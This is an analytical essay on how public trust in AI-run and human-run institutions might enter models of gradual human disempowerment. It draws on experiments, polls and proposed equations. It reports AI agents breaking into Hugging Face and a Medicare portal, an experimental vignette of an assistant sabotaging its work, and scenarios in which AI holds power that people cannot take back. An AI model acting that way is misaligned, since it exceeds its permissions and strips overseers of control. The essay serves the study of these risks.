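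The largest effect was on trust itself. After reading about a failure to prevent child abuse in a Pennsylvania county, 200 participants rated how much they would trust the Rhode Island police, from 1 to 7. Ratings averaged 2.52 if the police used an algorithm and 4.02 if they used a person (d = 1.13). Expecting another failure accounted for only about a quarter of this difference (0.36 of 1.5 points). Most of the rest may be a dislike of police using algorithms at all, so 1.13 would be a poor estimate of spillover in a model.

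### A rough value for spillover

Models usually express spillover as a fraction of the original loss of trust. If trust in one agency falls by 20 points and trust in similar agencies falls by 8, the fraction is 0.4. This fraction cannot be calculated from Longoni and colleagues' results, because participants never rated the system that had failed.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments that allow a rough estimate. About 720 Americans in the first and 684 in the second read about an assistant at work, either an AI or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it followed standard procedure. Participants rated how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to do various bad things, on a scale from 1 to 7.

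The next table shows the difference between the two versions. The last column is the change for the group divided by the change for the individual.

| Who misbehaved | Group | Change for the individual | Change for the group | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistant | Chatbot assistants | 1.90 | 1.19 | 0.63 |
| Human assistant | Human assistants | 2.63 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Named AI assistant | AIs in general | 2.79 | 1.10 | 0.39 |
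| Named human assistant | Humans in general | 2.88 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Manoli and colleagues conclude that people hold AIs to a double standard, because one AI's misconduct harmed the reputation of AIs in general, while one human's misconduct did not harm the reputation of humans in general. For institutions, the first two rows are more relevant, since people probably compare an official with other officials rather than with all humans. In that experiment, the difference in spillover between chatbots and human assistants was not statistically reliable (p = 0.07). The fraction was larger for chatbots partly because participants' opinion of the chatbot itself changed less.

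These fractions are uncertain. The paper says that participants' opinion of the individual chatbot worsened more than their opinion of the human assistant, but its averages show the reverse. The fraction also depends on the question. It was only 0.14 when participants in the second experiment rated how likely AIs were to do good things. The ratings also concern moral behavior, which is only part of trust. A modeler could start with about 0.5 for AI systems and 0.3 for officials in the same job, then try the same value for both.

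Even this modest difference could matter when many agencies use AI. Suppose that ten agencies each have one failure in a decade, that each failure lowers trust in that agency by 20 points, and that trust does not recover. The other nine agencies' failures would then lower trust in each agency by another 90 points if the fraction is 0.5, and by another 54 points if it is 0.3. Trust could not fall that far, and people would probably react less to the ninth failure than to the first. Still, trust in an agency might depend less on its own record than on the records of the other agencies.

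AI's reputation can fall further than humans' and still end up better. Participants who read about an AI's sabotage rated AIs in general as less likely to behave badly (3.61) than participants who read about a human's sabotage rated humans in general (4.15).

Neither team measured how long the effects lasted. Manoli and colleagues suggest testing people again after weeks or months. Until someone does, a modeler can estimate the size of the spillover but not its adjustment time.

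### Officials, algorithms and both

Longoni and colleagues also tested what changes when a person makes the final decision. They divided 304 participants into three groups. One group read about a failed algorithm in Michigan and judged an algorithm in Ohio, and another read about a failed official and judged another official. The third read about the failed algorithm but judged a system in which an algorithm would make the first calculation and a person the final decision.

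The expected failure was 5.39 for the algorithm alone, 4.60 for the official and 4.30 for the two together. The last two figures did not differ reliably. Human oversight therefore seems to remove the extra spillover, at least when people first hear about the arrangement. The experiment does not show what happens when a system with human oversight fails, but people might then lose trust in human oversight too.

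The participants also had to assume the oversight was real. An institution can be AI-run even if officials sign every decision, since an official who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may change almost none of them. If the public believes officials review them, it will trust the institution more than it should. When people find out, they may react as they would to a lie, and Schweitzer and colleagues' trust game suggests that trust is harder to repair after deception than after bad performance alone.

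People are also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Citizens cannot adjust an agency's decisions in this way, but a right to appeal to a person might have a similar effect.

In a survey experiment on AI in public administration, efficiency gains raised citizens' trust but made them feel less in control. Descriptions that emphasized the structural risks of handing decisions to AI sharply reduced both trust and the feeling of control.

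Findings on whom people blame are mixed. Manoli and colleagues cite research in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for accidents, and other research in which they blamed service robots less than the firms that used them. After a failure at an AI-run agency, people might doubt the ability of AI systems elsewhere and the integrity of the officials who chose to use AI. In a model with separate variables for ability and integrity, lost trust in ability could spread to other AI systems, and lost trust in integrity could spread to other parts of the government.

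### What people tell pollsters

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* contains the most favorable comparison for AI. The index is based on seven rounds of questions to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, and it reports that 58 percent trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked above chatbots.

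However, only 38 percent of about 1,058 participants in one CIP round trusted AI to make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. This question is closer to trust as the willingness to leave something in another party's hands. According to CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, agreement rose slightly in each of three rounds between March and August 2025.

The respondents may also use AI more than most people do. Two-thirds said they used it for emotional support at least once a month, which seems high for the world as a whole.

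American polls suggest much less trust in AI. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) asked 1,036 adults how likely they were to consider information factual if various parties had verified it. Only 9 percent answered "very" or "extremely" likely for an AI bot or agent, compared with 19 percent for federal agencies. The two surveys covered different populations and asked different questions, and people can distrust politicians but trust a statistics office. A modeler should therefore not use CIP's 58 percent as evidence that people would trust an AI-run agency more than a human-run one.

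People also distinguish AI products from the companies that make them. CIP found that 55 percent trusted AI chatbots but only about 34 percent trusted AI companies. An AI-run institution would involve at least the AI system, the company that built it and the agency that uses it, and people might trust each of these differently.

Several surveys show trust in AI falling or staying low while use grows:

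- Route Fifty's *Declining public trust in AI is a national-security problem* (2025) cites an Edelman survey in which trust in AI had fallen from 50 to 35 percent since 2019.
- Laughlin (2026), in *AI Trust Report 2026*, reports for the polling firm Morning Consult that trust declined as use rose between April 2025 and April 2026. AI had the tenth-highest distrust of 198 categories, after adjusting for how well people knew them.
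- YouGov (2026) found in February that people with at least a fair amount of trust in AI were a minority in every age group and party in the United States.
- Gallup and Bentley University found that Americans' attitudes to AI cooled in 2026 after improving for two years. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* gives the share who think AI does more harm than good as nearly 40 percent, up from 31 percent a year earlier.

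The answer depends considerably on the question. BusinessGhana's *As more Americans adopt AI tools* reports a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 55 percent of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. None of these polls asked about decisions by a court or a benefits office.

AI use can rise without a rise in trust, partly because people do not always choose to use it. In CIP's data, 75 percent of employees said their employers expected them to use AI at least weekly. A model that used adoption as a measure of trust would show trust in AI rising in a year when Morning Consult found it falling.

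### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, entered several outside systems without permission, including an Australian Medicare portal. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI later acknowledged in a technical report. These incidents resemble the sabotage in Manoli and colleagues' experiments more than the wrong calculations in Longoni and colleagues' articles, so they might lower people's opinion of AI's integrity as well as its ability.

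None of the polls described above isolates the effect of these incidents on trust. The decline Morning Consult measured came before July, so a lower figure later in the year could be part of the same trend. AP-NORC asked its questions between July 29 and August 10, but a single poll cannot show a change.

The most promising series is the National AI Opinion Monitor. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes three waves of this survey, the last between July 5 and August 1, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, so researchers could compare people who answered before that date with those who answered later. The comparison would be imperfect because the online sample was not random, the two groups might differ in other ways, and many respondents may not have heard of the attack.

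The AI agent in the Medicare incident was an intruder and did not make decisions for the agency. Australians who heard about the incident might trust AI less, or they might trust Medicare less for failing to keep the agent out. To separate these effects, pollsters would need to have asked the same people about both AI and Medicare, before and after the incident.

### Judging institutions that do not yet exist

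Hardly anyone has lived under an AI-run institution. The closest cases in the research are government programs that people ran with automated tools. In Michigan, one such system led the state to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of residents of fraud and seize millions of dollars from their wages and tax refunds. Longoni and colleagues' participants only read about such cases and then predicted how they would feel about an imaginary system in another state. As with Slovic's questionnaire, people may be poor at predicting how they would react.

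Surveys about chatbots have a different problem, because people can ignore a chatbot's advice or stop using it, but they cannot opt out of a decision to stop their pension. Some who trust a chatbot as an adviser might not trust the same system as an official. Others might come to trust it more if it answered their claims quickly and treated them fairly, but no opinion poll can measure that in advance.

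A government that planned to automate benefit decisions could provide much better evidence by first introducing the system at randomly chosen offices. Researchers would survey the same claimants before the change and every few months afterwards, including after the first well-publicized error. Claimants at offices that still relied on officials would show how much trust changed for other reasons, and claimants at automated offices where no error had occurred would show how far the loss of trust spread and how long it lasted. Researchers could also compare agencies. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, where they questioned 4,200 people about policing and varied whether a local sheriff or the FBI used AI.

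## Trust as a variable in models of human disempowerment

Accounts of gradual disempowerment tend to leave trust out of their equations, although much of what they include would depend on it. Adding trust requires deciding what it affects, which changes as people lose the ability to do without AI.

### Why governments need people to cooperate

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society without any sudden takeover by AI. People influence the economy, culture and the state explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems need them. A government needs workers who pay taxes, officials who carry out its policies and soldiers who might refuse an order, so it has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. As AI takes over their work, the government has less reason to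 do so.

This argument uses dependence on people, voluntary compliance and legitimacy (a government's accepted right to rule) as variables in place of trust. This suggests that distrust affects a government mainly when distrustful people can withhold something it needs. As an invented example, suppose that a loss of trust leads people to pay 10 percent less income tax. A government that gets 80 percent of its revenue from income tax would lose 8 percent of its revenue. A government that gets only 20 percent from income tax, and the rest from companies that run on AI, would lose 2 percent. People distrust both governments equally, but the second could ignore them with little loss of revenue.

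A model of human disempowerment needs a variable for how much an institution depends on people, or it will overstate the effect of distrust late in the process.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A collapse of trust followed by bans on AI would be one such interruption. A model without trust cannot produce this sequence, which is a good reason to include trust even if it turns out to have little effect.

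### Counting who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. Its model tracks decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a question if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member.

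For example, a five-person licensing board that decides by majority has ten minimal decisive coalitions, one for each set of three members. If AI systems replace two members, only one of the ten coalitions consists entirely of people. If they replace a third, none does, and the three AI systems can decide everything without the two remaining people.

Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and who belongs to them. They describe three ways for people to lose agency: fewer people take part in decisions, AI systems join the deciding groups, or AI systems control which options reach people. In the end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices.

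The report's summary does not list trust among its metrics or pathways, and it gives no estimated parameters. The closest substitute is coalition membership, which shows who has power but not whether anyone trusts them.

Trust could most easily enter models of human disempowerment through control over which options people see. A board of five people who rely on an AI system's shortlist keeps all ten of its human coalitions, but it may never see the options the system left out. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview, Boudreaux says he sets out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. He suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations. The override rate would be a useful measure of reliance but a poor measure of trust, because people may stop overriding a system when its advice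 improves or when they have no time to check it.

### A threshold in human capacity

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models what happens to institutions after AI matches people at most tasks. "Policy myopia" is the habit of reacting to visible crises while neglecting slower dangers. In the model, outrage makes human deliberation look too slow, so institutions delegate more decisions to AI. Their staff then lose the skill to challenge those decisions, which leads the institutions to delegate even more.

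With Sahoo's baseline values, the equation for human capacity is:

capacity next year = capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share delegated − 0.09 if capacity goes unused)

Capacity here means an institution's ability to contest and change what the AI recommends. An institution that delegates everything and leaves its own capacity unused loses 17 percent of its remaining capacity each year, so it has about 6 percent of its original capacity after 15 years and 2 percent after 20. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years in the baseline, 8 to 12 with faster erosion and 40 to 50 with slower erosion.

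Sahoo discusses trust but does not include it in the equations. Sahoo describes a "legitimacy paradox", in which an AI system working on problems too complex for people to check becomes "maximally trusted precisely when trust is most dangerous." In the equations, delegation depends only on outrage and lost capacity. A scandal involving an AI system would also cause outrage and so increase delegation to AI, which seems unlikely unless people blamed officials for the scandal.

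Sahoo chose 0.08 and 0.09 from ranges in other research and did not fit any of the rates to data. Some of the support is doubtful. The source for the decay of unused cognitive skills is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, and the source for losses when organizations change leaders has a title about superintelligence and corporate capitalism. Sahoo also cites a loss of 10 to 15 percent a month in people's ability to correct AI decisions as support for a similar loss per year, although 10 percent a month would compound to about 72 percent a year.

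The equation also has no term that raises capacity. Even if an institution delegated only 10 percent of its decisions and its staff stayed in practice, it would lose a third of its capacity in 50 years. Capacity would eventually fall below any threshold above zero, whatever the rates, so Sahoo's finding that a point of no return exists in all three scenarios follows from the form of the equation. Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under a full set of reforms. The printed equation cannot produce this, so the simulation must include something the equation omits.

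Sahoo tests the idea against American federal budgets, where spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars. These figures don't measure delegation to AI. They also appear to contain an error, since Sahoo describes the 2007 amount as about 86 percent of all federal spending, but total federal spending that year was well over $2 trillion.

### The claim that trust erodes 3 to 10 times faster

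EA Crux Project's *Trust Erosion Dynamics Model*, a page in an online knowledge base on the risks of AI, estimates that trust erodes 3 to 10 times faster than it builds, with a best estimate of 5 and "medium" confidence.

The copy last edited in December 2025 names no study for this ratio. It lists polls by Edelman, Pew and Gallup, and unspecified academic literature. A later version lists one study of trust asymmetry, *Vulnerability or resilience?* (Zhu, Yao and Jiang, 2023), but the ratio was on the page before the citation was added.

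The study does not give the ratio either. In the first of two experiments, 138 Chinese students could take a safe option that paid them and a partner ¥10 each, or a risky one that paid either ¥15 each, or ¥8 to the student and ¥22 to the partner. Some students thought the partner chose between the two risky outcomes, while others thought a random draw decided. After learning the outcome, they again rated their preference between the safe and risky options on a nine-point scale.

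When the partner decided, a bad outcome reduced willingness to take the risk more than a good outcome increased it, though the difference was right at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.050). When the draw decided, the difference was not reliable. The students gave their second rating right after a single outcome, so the experiment measured the size of the effect, not its speed. The partner was also anonymous, and the results may be different for an institution.

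The second experiment is more relevant to AI-run institutions, because people may know these mainly through published statistics. Another 148 students learned the odds without experiencing an outcome. Hearing that the partner would choose the fair split 80 percent of the time raised their willingness to take the risk about as much as hearing 20 percent lowered it. A published success rate might therefore affect trust more evenly than a series of incidents does. However, Zhu and colleagues kept only students who had first guessed that the odds were 50 percent, about a quarter of those screened for the condition in which a partner decided. The students' estimates of the odds also changed unevenly.

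Most other evidence suggests a smaller ratio. In the news experiments, one bad event had about twice the effect of one good event, and American trust in government has fallen and risen by similar amounts over two-year periods. Ratios between 3 and 10 can occur when people learn without bias from a mostly reliable system, but the ratio changes with the system's record, so a model should not treat it as a constant.

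EA Crux Project also gives thresholds without deriving them from data. It predicts "governance failure" if institutional trust drops below 20 percent, yet it puts trust in the American government at 18 percent in 2025.

### A minimal structure

The following structure is a proposal for adding trust to such a model. Nobody has calibrated it, and its numbers are invented unless a source is named. It has four stocks, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

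- H, trust in human-run institutions
- A, trust in AI-run institutions
- D, the percentage of public decisions delegated to AI
- C, human capacity, meaning the percentage of those decisions that people could still make competently

The equations are:

change in H per year = gain − loss × human scandals − spillover × loss × AI scandals

change in A per year = gain − loss × AI scandals − spillover × loss × human scandals

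change in D per year = (target share − D) / time to reorganize

change in C per year = (100 − D − C) / time to lose or regain skills

"Scandals" are failures that the public notices, counted per year. The gain is the trust an institution earns in a year of ordinary work, and the loss is the trust one scandal removes, which can differ between human and AI scandals. The target share of delegation depends on trust, cost and competition, and the modeler has to choose how much weight to give each. People can take back only as many decisions as they can handle, so the percentage they make themselves, 100 − D, can never exceed their capacity, C.

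Capacity moves toward the share of decisions that people make. If AI makes 80 percent of the decisions, capacity slowly falls toward 20 percent. Unlike in Sahoo's equation, capacity can also rise when people make a larger share of the decisions.

Fixed gains and losses make the arithmetic easy to follow, but a serious model should use one of the equations that keep trust between 0 and 100.

### Twenty years of scandals

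Suppose trust starts at 50 for human-run institutions and 40 for AI-run ones. Both gain 1 point a year and lose 10 points per noticed scandal. Human-run institutions have a scandal every 5 years and AI-run ones every 20. There is no spillover yet. The table shows trust just after any scandal that year.

| Year | Human-run | AI-run | AI-run, if AI scandals cost 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
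| 5 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 10 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 15 | 35 | 55 | 55 |
| 20 | 30 | 50 | 40 |

Trust in AI-run and human-run institutions is equal in year 5. After 20 years, AI-run institutions lead by 20 points, or by 10 if people punish an AI scandal twice as severely as a human one.

Trust in AI-run institutions rises while trust in human-run ones falls because the AI-run ones have scandals less often. The asymmetry alone cannot explain the difference, since one scandal cancels ten years of gains for both. If both had a scandal every 5 years, trust would fall to 30 and 20, and the original gap of 10 points would remain. An AI scandal would have to reduce trust by 40 points, four times as much as a human one, for trust in AI-run institutions to decline at the same average rate as trust in human-run ones.

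Halving the loss to 5 points per scandal for both still leaves AI-run institutions ahead, with trust ending at 55 compared with 50 for human-run ones. Estimating the rate of scandals is probably a better use of a modeler's time than refining the ratio of loss to gain.

Spillover can change this considerably. If each scandal lowers trust in the institutions involved by 10 points, and 30 percent of each loss carries over to the other stock, trust after 20 years is 27 for human-run institutions and 38 for AI-run ones. AI-run institutions lose 12 points from four scandals at human-run institutions and only 10 from their own single scandal.

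Whether trust carries over in this way is uncertain. McCombs School of Business' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust* describes 21 studies, with nearly 12,000 participants, in which having their trust kept or broken by one person affected how far people trusted another. Those studies measured spillover between people, though, and the experiments on AI measured it within the same kind of decision-maker. A scandal among officials could even raise trust in AI by making AI look better in comparison. If each human scandal added 3 points to trust in AI-run institutions instead of removing 3, that trust would end at 62, ignoring any effect of the AI scandal on trust in officials. The modeler should therefore try negative values for spillover too.

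### What a low rate of scandals can mean

The example assumes that AI-run institutions have a quarter as many noticed scandals. This may be because they are more trustworthy, but there are at least two other explanations.

AI may have fewer scandals only because it makes fewer decisions. If it makes 10 percent of decisions in the example, one scandal every 20 years is more than twice the human rate per decision. If AI made half of all decisions and each side kept its rate per decision, AI scandals would occur every 4 years and human ones every 9. Trust in AI-run institutions would fall by an average of 1.5 points a year, while trust in human-run ones would fall by only 0.1. A model that keeps the number of AI scandals constant as delegation grows will make AI look better than it is. If the number grows with delegation, the model gains a balancing loop, because success leads to more delegation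 and then to more scandals.

The public may also notice fewer of AI's failures. If AI-run and human-run institutions both failed every 5 years, but the public noticed only one AI failure in four, trust would follow the same path as in the table. Failures of agenda control would be especially hard to notice, because nobody sees the options the AI excluded.

A model needs separate variables for how often institutions fail and how often people find out:

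noticed failures = decisions made × failures per decision × share noticed

The share of AI failures that people notice probably depends on human capacity, since finding a subtle error requires understanding the work. This creates a reinforcing loop in which delegation reduces capacity, so people notice fewer failures, trust AI more and delegate more. As trust rose, it would depend less on whether AI was trustworthy. This loop could produce Sahoo's legitimacy paradox without any change in how people weigh good and bad news.

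Random audits could help distinguish these explanations. If skilled officials rechecked a sample of decisions every year without seeing the AI's answer, they could measure failures per decision without relying on the public to notice them. The audits would also keep some officials in practice. They would work less well for decisions with no clear right answer, such as how to divide a budget.

### Who gets the blame

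When an AI system wrongly stops someone's benefits, people may blame the system, the company that built it or the ministry that chose to use it. The model has only two trust stocks, so the modeler must divide the loss of trust between them.

In the example with a loss of 10 points per scandal and no other spillover, trust in human-run institutions ends at 24 instead of 30 if the public puts 60 percent of the blame for an AI scandal on officials. Trust in AI-run institutions ends at 56 instead of 50. Blaming officials for a bad AI system could therefore make people more willing to replace officials with AI. It could also have the opposite effect, because officials may avoid AI if they expect to be blamed for it.

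Decisions are also hard to classify as human or AI, because the capacity equation depends on who actually makes them and the trust equations depend on who the public thinks makes them. If officials sign whatever an AI recommends, the AI is in effect deciding, but the public may blame the officials for every failure.

Evidence on how people assign blame is mixed, so it is safest to run the model with all the blame on AI, with all of it on officials, and with a few splits in between. An AI company that serves many agencies may need its own trust stock.

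### When distrust cannot bring decisions back

Most simple models assume that people who lose trust in an institution use it less. But D represents reliance, which can stay high after trust has collapsed, especially if nobody can still do the work without AI.

Suppose people can initially make all public decisions competently, and AI then takes over 80 percent of them. Suppose also that people's capacity adjusts with a time constant of 12.5 years, which gives the same initial loss at full delegation as Sahoo's rate of 0.08 a year. The next table shows how much of the delegated 80 percent people could take back immediately.

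| Years since AI took over 80% of decisions | Human capacity | Share of all decisions that people could take back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 5 | 74% | 54% |
| 10 | 56% | 36% |
| 20 | 36% | 16% |
| 30 | 27% | 7% |

A scandal in year 5 could still lead people to take back much of what they had delegated. If people first notice a scandal in year 20, as in the earlier example, trust might fall just as far, but they could take back only a fifth. Rare failures therefore keep trust high, but they may also delay the loss of trust until people can no longer act on it.

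Once people have taken back all the decisions they can handle, their capacity stops changing, because the equation moves capacity toward the share of decisions they make, and that share cannot exceed their capacity. They could raise it further only through separate training, or by accepting poor decisions for some years while they learn. Training that added 2 points a year would take about 17 years to raise capacity from 36 to 70. This trap is partly a result of the simple equation, since people often learn by attempting things they can't yet do well. But somebody still has to tolerate the mistakes, which is difficult in a hospital or a court.

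Boudreaux gives similar reasons why lost agency might not return. People may lack the skills to take back control, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. He adds that AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back. None of the four stocks represents this condition.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that an institution that no longer needs people's taxes, labor or compliance can ignore their distrust, even when they have the skills to replace it. People's capacity to replace an institution therefore has to include political and legal power as well as expertise. A retired judge, for example, might be able to decide a case well but have no authority to do so.

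*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats effective human agency as a quantity from 0 to 1 but does not estimate it. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. In the minimal structure, people could still reverse their dependence if D and C were both high, but a high D with a very low C would be much closer to permanent disempowerment. The paper also notes that meaningful agency does not require people to supervise every action, so even 80 percent delegation need not be disempowerment if people choose the goals and can change them.

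People could be more comfortable delegating to AI if they kept the ability to withdraw. In Slovic's questionnaire, the good news with the strongest effect on trust was that local citizens had the authority to shut the nuclear plant down. A similar power over AI might have the same effect, but the reassurance would be misleading unless the service could run without the AI. Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing whether organizations could restore human decision-making, and Sahoo would reserve some important decisions for people so that they stay in practice.

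### Brake or accelerator

If trust is easy to lose and hard to regain, delegation to AI could slow. For example, if an AI-run benefits office makes a serious error, trust in AI might drop and ministers might refuse to automate other offices for years. A slower recovery of trust gives people more time to fix the problem and maintain their own skills. On this view, the asymmetry is a useful safeguard, although it may also keep out systems that would have served people well.

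The same asymmetry could speed up delegation to AI. Human-run institutions make most decisions today. If people are slow to forgive those institutions' scandals, trust in officials stays low, and AI looks attractive because it has not yet had time to disappoint people. Americans' trust in government can rise within months when new politicians take over, which suggests that people do not always extend their distrust to a replacement. Some might welcome AI in the same way.

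Whether people keep delegating decisions to AI depends partly on what they compare it with. In the example where an AI scandal lowers trust by 20 points, trust in AI-run institutions falls to 40 in year 20, while trust in human-run ones is 30. The scandal stops further delegation if people accept AI decisions only when their trust in AI is above 50, but if they choose whichever institutions they trust more, delegation continues even in the week after the scandal. The trust figures are identical in both cases, so measuring trust more accurately would not show which rule people follow.

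Whether the accelerator or the brake is stronger also depends on whose failures cause scandals. While AI makes few decisions, human failures will usually be more common, which favors the accelerator. As AI takes over more decisions, its failures should multiply and strengthen the brake, provided people still notice them. By then, however, people may have lost much of their ability to withdraw. This sequence is worrying, but it follows from the assumptions and nobody has observed it.

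Polls do not yet show which effect is stronger. In the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys, most respondents trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives, but only a minority trusted AI to make better decisions on their behalf. Better evidence would come from asking the same people, before and after a scandal among officials, whether they would accept AI in those officials' place. Support for AI should rise if losing trust in officials accelerates the move to AI, and fall if the distrust spreads to AI as well.

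### If cost and competition decide

Public trust may matter less to disempowerment than it seems. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition, efficiency and the control AI offers lead to delegation, and these have little to do with public trust. An agency with a shrinking budget may automate because it can't afford not to, and a firm that distrusts AI may still use it because its competitors do. The people affected by these decisions often have no say in them.

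A modeler can represent this objection with a weight on trust, w, between 0 and 1:

target share = w × share the public would accept + (1 − w) × share that cost and competition favor

Suppose that cost and competition favor delegating 90 percent of decisions, and that a scandal cuts the share the public would accept from 50 to 20 percent. If w, the weight on public acceptance, is 0.5, the target for delegation falls from 70 to 55 percent. If w is 0.1, it falls from 86 to 83 percent, and modeling the trust asymmetry accurately would hardly affect the forecast of delegation or human capacity. If w is 0, the modeler could delete both trust stocks without changing that forecast.

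People are using AI more while trusting it less, which is some evidence that the weight w is low, at least in private life and at work. It is weaker evidence about courts and ministries, where voters and judges can stop a program even if it saves money. One could estimate w by comparing public agencies that have similar budgets and similar access to AI, in places where trust in AI differs. If they automate at the same speed, public trust probably has little effect. Officials' own trust in the AI systems they buy may still matter, and polls of the general public don't measure it.

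A constant weight w could also be misleading, because public trust might have almost no effect on thousands of routine purchases and then decide an election after a disaster. The model could instead set w low in ordinary years and much higher for a year or two after a major scandal. Even then, a vote to withdraw from AI would change only as many decisions as people could still make themselves.
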